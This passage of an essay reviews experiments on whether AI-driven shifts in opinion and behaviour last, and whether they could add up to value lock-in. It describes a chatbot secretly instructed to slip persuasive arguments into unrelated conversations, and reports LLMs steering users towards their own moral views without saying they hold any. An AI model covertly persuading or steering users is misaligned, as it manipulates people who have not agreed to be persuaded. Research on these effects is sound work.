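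The conversations also made people more favourable to the petitions, but those that changed opinions most didn't win the most signatures. In the first experiment, an AI told to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for an AI given a variety of other instructions, while signing rose by about 12 and 13 points respectively. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and giving facts about the issue again changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

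The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Many of the people who signed probably did so without changing their opinion of the issue.

### Why the two effects can be unrelated

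The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions more also tended to win more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations compare group averages, which can hide a strong connection between what each person believes and what they do. In an invented example, two groups of 100 people talk with an AI about a petition. One group's AI gives facts, while the other's helps people plan how to sign.

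| | Facts | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| People whose support rose | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, signed | 20 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| People whose support did not rise | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, signed | 12 (20%) | 27 (30%) |
| Total who signed | 32 | 32 |

In both groups, people whose support rose were more likely to sign than the others. The facts raised support in four times as many people as the planning did, but led to no more signatures, because planning led more people to sign without changing their opinions. A researcher who saw only the totals would find no connection between changing opinions and changing behaviour.

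The AI won most of its extra signatures from people who already agreed with the petition, which is some evidence that belief affects whether people sign. If it didn't, signatures from everyone else should have been about as easy to get.

The correlations are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.05 across 15 points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and a correlation of 0.18 across eight points has an interval of about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which would make any connection harder to see. By contrast, when Webb and Sheeran compared entire experiments, they found that those that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. Their experiments ranged from failures to large successes, whereas every strategy in the second petition experiment worked. Intending to do something is also closer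 to doing it than having a favourable opinion of it is.

The petition results mean that researchers can't choose the best way to change behaviour by looking at which conversation changes opinions most. In moral persuasion, a chatbot may get many people to act while barely changing what they think is right, or it may change their ratings a lot with little effect on what they do.

### Giving money, and giving again

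Hackenburg and colleagues, whose study of British political opinions included the ten-month follow-up, also ran an experiment on donations. Participants talked by text for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Afterwards, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group talked about a non-political topic.

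| | People | Extra share of the £1 donated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Compared with the control group, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. More people donated after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser, and those who donated gave more. The AI focused on what a donation achieves, such as what a given sum pays for, rather than how serious the problem is. This kind of information had helped win signatures in the petition experiments. The canvassers might have done better in person, where they could use their voices and faces.

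About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants another £1 bonus and the same choice. They detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 points to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the lead remained.

This is weak evidence that behaviour fades faster than belief, because the study would probably have missed a small lasting effect. A seventh of the AI's effect on political opinions remained after a median of ten months. If a seventh of the 21.3-point effect on behaviour had also lasted, it would have been only 3 points. The control group had just 341 people at the start, and even on the first day the estimate of the AI's effect could have been off by almost 5 points either way.

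We also can't tell from a smaller second donation whether the belief lasted. A participant who kept her second pound may have stopped thinking that she ought to give, or she may have thought that she had already done her share. Psychologists call the second possibility moral licensing, when doing something good makes people feel freer to do less afterwards.

### One act or a habit

An AI needs to influence someone for only a few minutes to get a signature or a donation, because she can act while the request is in front of her, the AI has just reminded her why it matters, and nothing else is competing for her attention. Getting her to eat less meat requires influencing hundreds of later choices, which she will make when she is hungry, in a hurry or out with friends.

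Many of those choices are mostly habit. When people often do the same thing in the same place, it tends to become a habit that the setting triggers with little thought. A student who always buys a chicken sandwich at the same counter can agree with every argument against it and still buy one before she remembers any of them. She has to remember her belief at the counter repeatedly, until she is used to buying something else. Stable intentions predict behaviour much better than unstable ones. Conner and Norman cite a study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for those with unstable ones.

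Some single acts have effects that can outlast the belief behind them. Someone who sets up a monthly donation during a ten-minute conversation will keep giving until she cancels it, even if she has forgotten why she started. Registering as an organ donor works in much the same way. An AI that changed someone's belief for only an afternoon could therefore affect their behaviour for years. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Hackenburg and colleagues name large or recurring donations among the outcomes researchers should study next.

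Lasting behaviour is weak evidence of a lasting belief when the behaviour continues by itself, but much better evidence when people have to choose again each time.

### What a test of lasting moral behaviour would record

The research on students' meat purchases comes closest to a suitable test, because it followed many ordinary choices. A version with an AI would need to record:

- what people bought or did for several weeks before the conversation;
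- the same behaviour for at least six months afterwards, from receipts or other records where possible, since even professors of ethics seem to misreport what they eat;
- how many chances each person had to act, because someone who stops using the canteen will also stop buying meat there;
- whether she thinks the behaviour is wrong, before the conversation, straight after it and at every follow-up;
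- related behaviour elsewhere, in case she eats less meat at lunch and more at dinner, or gives to one charity by giving less to another.

Researchers would also have to separate a change of belief from a push to act. An AI could argue to one group that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, help a second group plan meals without it but make no moral argument, do both with a third group, and discuss something else with a control group. Researchers should separately analyse the people who already thought buying this meat was wrong, because any change in their behaviour would come from a push to act on that belief. If people who had seen nothing wrong with it were still buying less after six months, and still said it was wrong, the argument would be the most likely explanation.

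Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the share of people's meals containing meat has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the lasting effect is a fall of 3 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group to finish the trial. Good records of what people ate beforehand could roughly halve that number.

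## What changes when people use AI in everyday life

In nearly every experiment on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to have the conversation and chose its subject. In everyday life, people may never come across the argument. These experiments therefore measure how much an argument moves the people who hear it, but not how many people would hear it. An argument's average effect on a population is the share of people who hear it multiplied by its average effect on them. An argument that moves people by 10 points but reaches one person in fifty shifts average opinion by 0.2 points, while one that moves people by 1 point but reaches half of them shifts it by 0.5 points.

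### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants who already used another AI system could transfer the information it had about them. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

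For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The chatbot used stealth persuasion, which means slipping arguments into conversations about other things. It could bring up the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. For example, an opponent of the policy who asked whether AI would replace accountants might read that a basic income could help people who lose their jobs.

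Everyone else used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, the researchers assigned 632 of these people to one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other participants chatted about autumn.

| | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD units) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
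| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |

One open conversation changed opinions roughly ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden arguments was growing.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news summary and suggested financial topics on its home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, or roughly two conversations per person over eight weeks. Ordinary users would probably have encountered it less often, because the researchers were paying participants to have at least ten conversations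 a week and had chosen a policy that could come up naturally in many conversations.

Velez and colleagues emphasise that persuasive conversations rarely arise by themselves, but the weakness of the hidden arguments explains more of the tenfold gap than this rarity does. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached. Reaching everyone would have doubled the average effect, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as strong. The 0.07 estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its interval, which runs from 0 to 0.14, is well below the open conversation's 0.36. A passing mention gives people little to think about, and in a typical stealth conversation the sentences that named the policy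 came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

Fading may also explain part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas many people had encountered the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those the argument reached was 0.14. With a one-week window, the estimate was 0.09. Effects that fade within days would produce this pattern, but people who talk about the economy that often may also be easier to persuade about it.

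The researchers planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. Nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect would have lasted. If it had faded as fast as the effects of GPT-4o's conversations about British politics, about 0.14 would have remained after a month.

People who heard the argument more often didn't change their opinions any further. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would offer, then compared the third with the most predicted openings to the third with the fewest. The first group had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations and the second had 0.8. That is a difference of only about one conversation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of fifty.

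A determined company could do more than the researchers did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. But it would also have to persuade people on harder topics than a basic income, about which few Americans have firm views.

### A slanted conversation about social media

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test with the 4,423 people who had enrolled. For nine days in July 2026, the researchers instructed the chatbot to tell some participants about the benefits of social media for mental health whenever the subject came up, and to give the others a balanced account. They paid participants to raise the subject. Opinions in the first group were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media during those nine days and 0.101 three weeks later, so 60 per cent of the effect remained.

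| Weeks since the first measurement | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | About 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (SD units) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Of the later results, only those at three and seven weeks are statistically significant on their own. By the end, about 16 per cent of the effect remained, but the uncertainty interval includes both no effect and more than half of the original effect. Changes in opinion on British policy faded in roughly the same way. However, some participants may have answered the first survey days after their conversation, when part of the effect had already faded.

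Answers to individual questions show that the conversation changed what people thought the facts were without detectably changing what they thought should be done. People who heard the one-sided account agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and about 0.1 after eight weeks. Their support for banning children under 16 from social media, the question closest to a moral judgment, fell by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

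### Moral questions that users raise themselves

In the main eight-week experiment, the chatbot could bring in its hidden arguments for or against a basic income only when someone mentioned money or work. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she should move her father into a care home raises the moral question herself, and the whole reply will be about it. She may also be easier to influence than the average participant in an experiment, since people mostly ask for advice when they are undecided. The social media test is a better model for her situation than the main experiment, because its participants also discussed the subject directly with an assistant whose slant they didn't know about. Its initial effect was about five times as large as that of the basic income arguments.

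But people seldom talk to AI about the moral questions they argue about in public. On the researchers' service, 0.04 per cent of conversations were about abortion and 0.3 per cent were about immigration. At ten conversations a week, the average user would discuss abortion about once every five years. Velez and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude, of conversations in the United States in late September 2026. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

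Questions about how to treat a parent, a friend or a colleague probably come up much more often, but these categories don't count them. Each is about a different situation, so advice on one may change a single decision without affecting any belief that other people share. The advice would have a broader effect if it leaned the same way in many situations, for example by favouring people's own wishes over their duties to their families. A user could then encounter the same principle in conversations about her father, her job and her marriage without discussing it directly.

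Chatbots can lean one way on such questions without being told to. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), researchers at several universities found that AI systems tend to leave religious perspectives out of their answers on subjects such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. When people asked about converting, the systems subtly steered them towards some faiths and away from others. These studies looked at what the systems tell people, so they don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

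### How many people ask AI for moral advice

Many people ask AI for advice. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey by Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Sixty-eight per cent had asked AI for advice, and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. But the advice could have been about anything, such as which phone to buy, and not necessarily about a moral question.

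Surveys about personal matters give lower figures. The Pew Research Center found that 10 per cent of American adults, and 20 per cent of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026). An Elon University survey comes closer to moral advice. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27 per cent of American adults said they used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and 53 per cent of these turned to it for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. That is about 14 per cent of all adults. Many of these situations raise a moral question, such as whether to forgive someone or keep a secret, but others are only a matter of tact.

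For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked 695 Americans in two 2025 surveys how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from never to at least once a day. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. They did so even though religious people have scripture and clergy to turn to, and church leaders have warned against relying on AI.

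Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they seek more moral advice in general. How often people used 13 other sources of advice, none of them religious or AI, accounted for 81 per cent of the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot in the first survey, and 66 per cent in the second. Seeing chatbots as a trustworthy authority on morality explained a smaller part. General respect for authority explained nothing further after allowing for the other factors. All these answers come from a single questionnaire, so the researchers can't be sure what causes what.

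If the pattern holds, the people who most often ask AI about morality also most often ask other people. A chatbot's advice would then be one opinion among several, and would influence them less than it would someone who asked nobody else. Religious people may also be especially likely to get answers that leave religion out, and to notice that they do.

### Help with writing

AI can also influence people who haven't asked for its opinion. Many email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence, and these suggestions can favour one side of an issue. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment in which Cornell University researchers tested this. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, and most didn't notice the bias. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," said Mor Naaman,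 one of the researchers.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with 2,582 people in two experiments. Participants wrote about a social issue while an assistant offered biased suggestions, and the views they reported afterwards had again moved towards the assistant's position. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, although such warnings often protect people against misinformation, as Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

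The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people come to believe what they have written themselves. Similarly, in the choice-blindness experiments, people who had to explain a false answer moved further towards it. But this can't be the whole explanation if Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* is right that suggestions influence even people who ignore them. Reading a suggestion may be enough to bring one side's reasons to mind and crowd out the other's.

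The experiments with writing assistants also guaranteed exposure, because everyone had to write about the issue on which the assistant was biased. They therefore don't show that writing assistants are more dangerous than the chatbot with hidden arguments. Most emails are about meetings and deliveries, so an assistant has no chance to suggest a view of the death penalty in them. It could influence most the people who regularly write about moral questions, such as students, journalists and clergy, and their readers would then meet its arguments second-hand. The participants also gave their views straight after writing, when the sentences were still fresh in their minds.

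### What could make the influence stronger

People may be more open to an assistant they know and trust. During the first four weeks of the experiment by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The hidden arguments then had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who trusted it and 0.021 on the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* describes an October 2026 poll in which more than half of the British adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. These people chose to ask, so they probably thought well of AI already.

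An assistant that remembers its user could choose the reasons most likely to appeal to her, or remind her of a conclusion she reached last month. A reminder could matter more than a better argument, because it would renew a fading change of mind. The eight-week experiment can't show how much memory adds, since participants in every group could import their preferences from another system. When Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot matched its appeals to people's moral concerns, the advantage was no longer detectable after a week.

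Repeated exposure to an AI's answers can change people's judgements in simpler tasks. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more happy or more sad overall. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33 per cent of the time. After 300 trials, their own judgements had become more biased. But people have little reason to defend a first impression of a group of faces, and these participants saw the AI's answers hundreds of times in one session, while participants in the stealth experiment encountered the argument about twice in two months.

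### What could make it weaker

In everyday life, people also hear from others who disagree with the AI. The woman who asked about her father may talk to her brother, who will have to do half the visiting, and to a neighbour who regrets making the same choice. They can keep bringing the subject up for months, while a chatbot usually discusses it only when she brings it up. But their influence depends on what she tells them. People may ask a chatbot because they don't want to discuss something with their family.

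Users can also switch to another system. People exposed to the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (each by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale). They didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to stay. Switching would weaken the influence of a slant that only one company's models have, but would do little about a slant shared by every company's models, such as leaving out religion.

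The simplest limit on AI persuasion in everyday life is boredom, because many people avoid politics when they have the choice and a chatbot that lectures is tiresome. Velez and colleagues took 437 user messages that the chatbot had answered with a hidden argument, and generated a second reply to each that was instructed to persuade openly. A program that predicts which answers users prefer rated the original reply higher in 67 per cent of cases, and in 80 per cent of those where the second reply argued about a basic income. Even in a survey, some people quit rather than finish talking with Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot, and someone who only wanted help with a recipe would probably leave sooner.

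## Whether short-lived shifts can add up to value lock-in

People may keep consulting the same few AI systems for decades, and each conversation can renew a shift in their moral beliefs before it disappears. Without such renewal, an influence that moves people by one point and mostly wears off within a month seems unlikely to settle a society's values for centuries. Whether renewed shifts could lead to value lock-in depends on what keeps a society's values in place.

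### Why values might stop changing

The philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a chapter on value lock-in. He compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but may cool and set. According to the LessWrong post *What is lock-in?*, one of his examples is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when many philosophies competed. It ended when emperors suppressed some of the schools, and Confucianism later became the official doctrine. The Crooked Timber blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls several of MacAskill's claims contentious, including that society is still fairly easy to shape and that flexible periods tend to give way to rigid ones.

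In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the constant change in values so far doesn't rule out lock-in, because people who wanted to control the future lacked the means. They died, couldn't choose the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all of these limits.

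Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a government with no military rivals could make its constitution last indefinitely. The government could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, replace soldiers and police with AIs that obey it, and store copies of the AGI in many places so that no local disaster destroys them all. Human officials slowly reinterpret the rules they inherit, but this government could restart an unchanged copy of the original AGI and ask it about each new situation. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if researchers learn how to give an AGI the goals they intend, but it does not argue that this is likely.

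Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. They might secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", so the point of no return could come before anyone has built an AGI that can enforce a constitution.

Even people who take value lock-in seriously have doubts about it. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post about the weakest parts of its author's own argument that this century may be decisive, calls the author's earlier case for societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". Some of the mechanisms for lock-in may also matter less than they seem to. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years.

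### Routes that don't depend on persuasion

Global value lock-in depends on the values of powerful actors, so it could happen even if most of the population disagreed with those values. A government with an AGI-enforced constitution, for example, doesn't have to change anyone's mind. Many of MacAskill's historical examples involve force. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

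Other routes to lock-in don't depend on argument, so they could work even if the effect of every persuasive conversation wore off overnight. A ruler who never ages could stay in office, and a group that settled distant star systems might keep them indefinitely if they were easy to defend. Designers could choose the values of new beings, including the AIs that MacAskill expects to make up most of the future population. A regime's subjects would then sincerely support it from the beginning.

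Persuasion could still help someone take power, for instance if it helps a party win an election that lets it rewrite the constitution. It could also give rulers a motive to entrench themselves. MacAskill lists highly persuasive new ideologies among the upheavals they might want to guard against.

How long individual beliefs last matters most for a different route to value lock-in. In this route, ordinary people and their leaders come to share the same values because they keep consulting AI systems that lean the same way.

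### What monthly conversations add up to

Suppose someone has one conversation a month with an AI that always argues for the same moral view. Each conversation moves her 13 points towards it, about the average immediate effect in the longest study of AI persuasion on policy, and 40 per cent of any shift survives to the next month. If the effects simply add, the total just after each conversation approaches

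13 + 13 × 0.4 + 13 × 0.4² + … = 13 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 21.7 points

| Points above her usual view | 1st conversation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after it | 13.0 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.1 | 21.7 |
| Just before the next | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 |

The shift stops growing because someone who is 21.7 points from her usual view loses 13 of those points in a month, which is as many as the next conversation adds. A hundred conversations therefore move her barely further than four. If she stops talking to the AI, 1.4 points of the shift remain after three months and about 0.1 after six.

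In everyday use the effect would probably be much smaller. If each conversation shifts opinion by 1 point, the total shift levels off at 1.7 points just after a conversation and 0.7 just before the next. Even these figures may be too high for arguments that users haven't asked for, since eight weeks of hidden arguments for or against a basic income moved opinion by only about 1 point in total.

Assuming that the shifts simply add up probably overstates the total, because someone who already mostly agrees has less room to move, and the fifth conversation may contain little she hasn't heard. But repetition could also help her remember the arguments, as it does when students revise for an exam, so more than 40 per cent of the shift might survive each month. No experiment has repeated the same moral argument every month for a year.

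If the calculation is roughly right, people's opinions depend on what the AI has argued recently and hardly at all on what it argued years ago. If its developer retrained it to argue the opposite, a woman who was 8.7 points above her usual view would be 4.3 points below it after one conversation with it. An AI can therefore hold a population's views in place for decades, even if each effect fades within months, but only if people keep using it and it keeps arguing for the same views.

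How stable the AI's values are may then matter more than how long anyone's beliefs last. Companies now replace their models every few months, and a new model may give different advice, as o1-mini did on the bridge case. But the methods that *AGI and Lock-in* describes for preserving an AGI's goals could also keep an AI adviser's goals constant, just as they could a constitution's.

### What would let a shift outlast the AI

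The calculation assumes that every shift eventually disappears. The follow-ups on political opinions are also compatible with about 14 per cent of each shift lasting, or with shifts fading along a power curve. The table shows what these possibilities would mean for an AI that moves people by 1 point every month for ten years, again using simple addition. All columns except the last give the shift just before the next conversation.

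| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | 5 years after the conversations stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% survives each month | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 14% lasts, the rest fades | 2.1 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| Power curve | 2.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

If each conversation leaves a small permanent shift, those shifts could add up over many conversations to become the largest part of the total change, even if each is too small to notice on its own. Under the power curve, every shift eventually fades, but so slowly that new shifts add to what remains of the old ones.

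These totals can't be taken literally. Shifts of 13 points a month, with 14 per cent of each lasting, would add up to more than 100 points on a 100-point scale in less than five years. The part that lasts must at some stage shrink with repetition, but nobody knows when.

Age could also matter, because an adult whose new opinion fades mostly drifts back to what she thought before, while a child who first hears about a moral question from an AI may have no earlier opinion to return to. The follow-up studies of AI persuasion didn't test children. MacAskill raises a related worry about moral progress, which may depend partly on new generations forming their own views as older ones die. That source of change could disappear if designers give new beings today's values. A milder version of the same problem would arise if children learned about right and wrong mainly from an AI with fixed values.

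A law can stay in force after its supporters have changed their minds. A campaign that used AI conversations to win a referendum would need the shift to last only until polling day. Repealing the law would then take a new majority. MacAskill points out that the US Constitution has preserved some of its framers' values for more than two centuries. Social norms can have a similar effect. If people go along with a view because everyone around them seems to hold it, they may pressure one another to conform long after the arguments have stopped persuading them.

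### Feedback between people and AI

In the cases discussed so far, the AI influences people but learns nothing from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people and AI influence each other. Companies train LLMs partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If an LLM has already influenced those people, the next version may learn the earlier version's opinions from them, and the training will treat these opinions as independent evidence.

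Their mathematical model describes people estimating an unknown number. Each person makes observations that contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, and each person combines that report with her own observations. If there are N − 1 users, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂, the group locks in a false answer when

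(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.11. One user's observation starts with a weight of 1 and enters the AI's estimate with a weight of 0.11. When the AI reports back, each user gives the observation a weight of 0.11 × 0.11, or 0.0121. Across all users, its total weight is now 1.21, more than it started with, and after another round it is 1.46. The group becomes increasingly confident in whatever the early observations happened to suggest, and new evidence can't outweigh them. If both weights are 0.09, the total falls to 0.81 and then 0.66, so old errors fade and the group finds the right answer.

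With millions of users, very small weights would cross the threshold, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The equations leave out conversations between users and anything the AI learns from other sources.

Users in this model combine their own observations with the AI's latest report, so they don't have to remember what it said before. Anyone who stopped consulting it would immediately go back to her own evidence. The false belief persists because the loop keeps running. Like the monthly calculation, this model can therefore produce a lasting shared belief without any lasting individual change.

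Moral questions may have no true answer for observations to reveal, so the result about false beliefs doesn't carry over directly, but the loss of variety in beliefs could. To explore this, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised what the 100 believed. They discussed four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions started out varied and then gathered near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence and nobody else to ask.

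They also looked for signs of a loop in 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT's underlying models, recorded over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion.

| | What happened to the variety of these concepts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 users, over time | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo users, over time | Rose |
| At three switches to a newer version | The trend turned downwards each time |
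| The most active 1% of users, after updates | Lower on all six measures, but significantly so on only two |

One would expect the downward turns if each new version had absorbed opinions that earlier versions had spread. But Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the turns happened, and call the evidence preliminary. An update can also change what people use a chatbot for. The measure covers what people write about, not what they believe, so it could fall because more users asked for help with similar school essays. The rise among GPT-3.5 Turbo users suggests that people may also explore more subjects as they learn what a chatbot can do.

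### Whether AI systems lean the same way

If different chatbots push in different directions, much of their influence on average opinion will cancel out. The rule-based and outcome-based LLMs of Lyu and colleagues show that chatbots can push in different directions. Lock-in depends on how the systems lean when nobody has told them to persuade.

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six LLMs and 220 contested questions, such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. Each LLM first had to pick a side. In separate conversations, a user then leaned towards one side or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. Other LLMs scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for supporting the side the LLM had picked. If an LLM's reply scores 4 when the user agrees with it and 2 when the user disagrees, the average,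 3, measures how strongly its own view shapes its replies, and half the difference, 1, measures how far it follows the user.

All six LLMs pulled more than four times as hard towards their own side on moral questions as on public policy. In 85 per cent of the replies that criticised only the user's side, the LLM didn't say that it had a view of its own. LLMs from different companies didn't all pick the same sides, so each would draw its users towards a different set of opinions. This could make the users of one chatbot more alike without making society as a whole more uniform.

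The systems also differed in how they handled public policy. Grok 4.6 often argued for its own side whatever the user thought, three of the others mostly sided with the user, and two reached no verdict in nearly nine out of ten replies. The researchers scored only single replies and didn't test whether anyone changed their mind. They also found no public test of moral advice comparable to existing tests of political bias.

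Chatbots do seem to share some leanings widely. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo report a bias towards the status quo in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). Part of their study put policy dilemmas to six chatbots. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already the policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

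The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent, and presented each plan once as new and once as already in place. Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots said to go ahead with about 70 per cent of existing plans but 34 per cent of new ones. Differences between chatbots accounted for 6.2 per cent of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

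This bias doesn't favour any particular set of values. It would lead chatbots to defend a strict law in a country that has one and the absence of that law in a country that doesn't, so it could preserve differences between societies while making each of them harder to change. It could also prolong the effects of temporary persuasion, because AI advice may help to keep a law in place after the short-lived shift in opinion that produced it has faded.

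However, there are good reasons to be careful about change. Repealing a policy may waste money and break promises, which a short question leaves out. In University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes says that favouring the status quo might be good elsewhere, for example with proven medical advice. The researchers also found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

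PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a related bias in personal dilemmas. Maximilian Maier and colleagues found that LLMs favoured doing nothing, and answering "no", more than people did. A preference for "no" doesn't consistently favour one moral position either, since it would discourage both someone who asked whether she should report a colleague and someone who asked whether she should keep quiet about him.

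Other research suggests that chatbots adjust to the person asking. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compared LLMs' attitudes to the environment and found no systematic link between how much their answers favoured sustainability and where the LLMs came from or how large they were. It also found that their answers shifted to match the user's stated ideology. An LLM that does this wouldn't bring everyone to the same view, but it could make people on every side more certain and less willing to reconsider.

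### Moral progress and rival systems

AI arguments could also make lock-in less likely, or at least less harmful. A chatbot can make the best case for a view that nobody in a user's family or town holds, and it can point out inconsistencies in the user's views. If societies today are making serious moral mistakes, perhaps in how they treat animals, an AI that helped people notice them sooner would be valuable.

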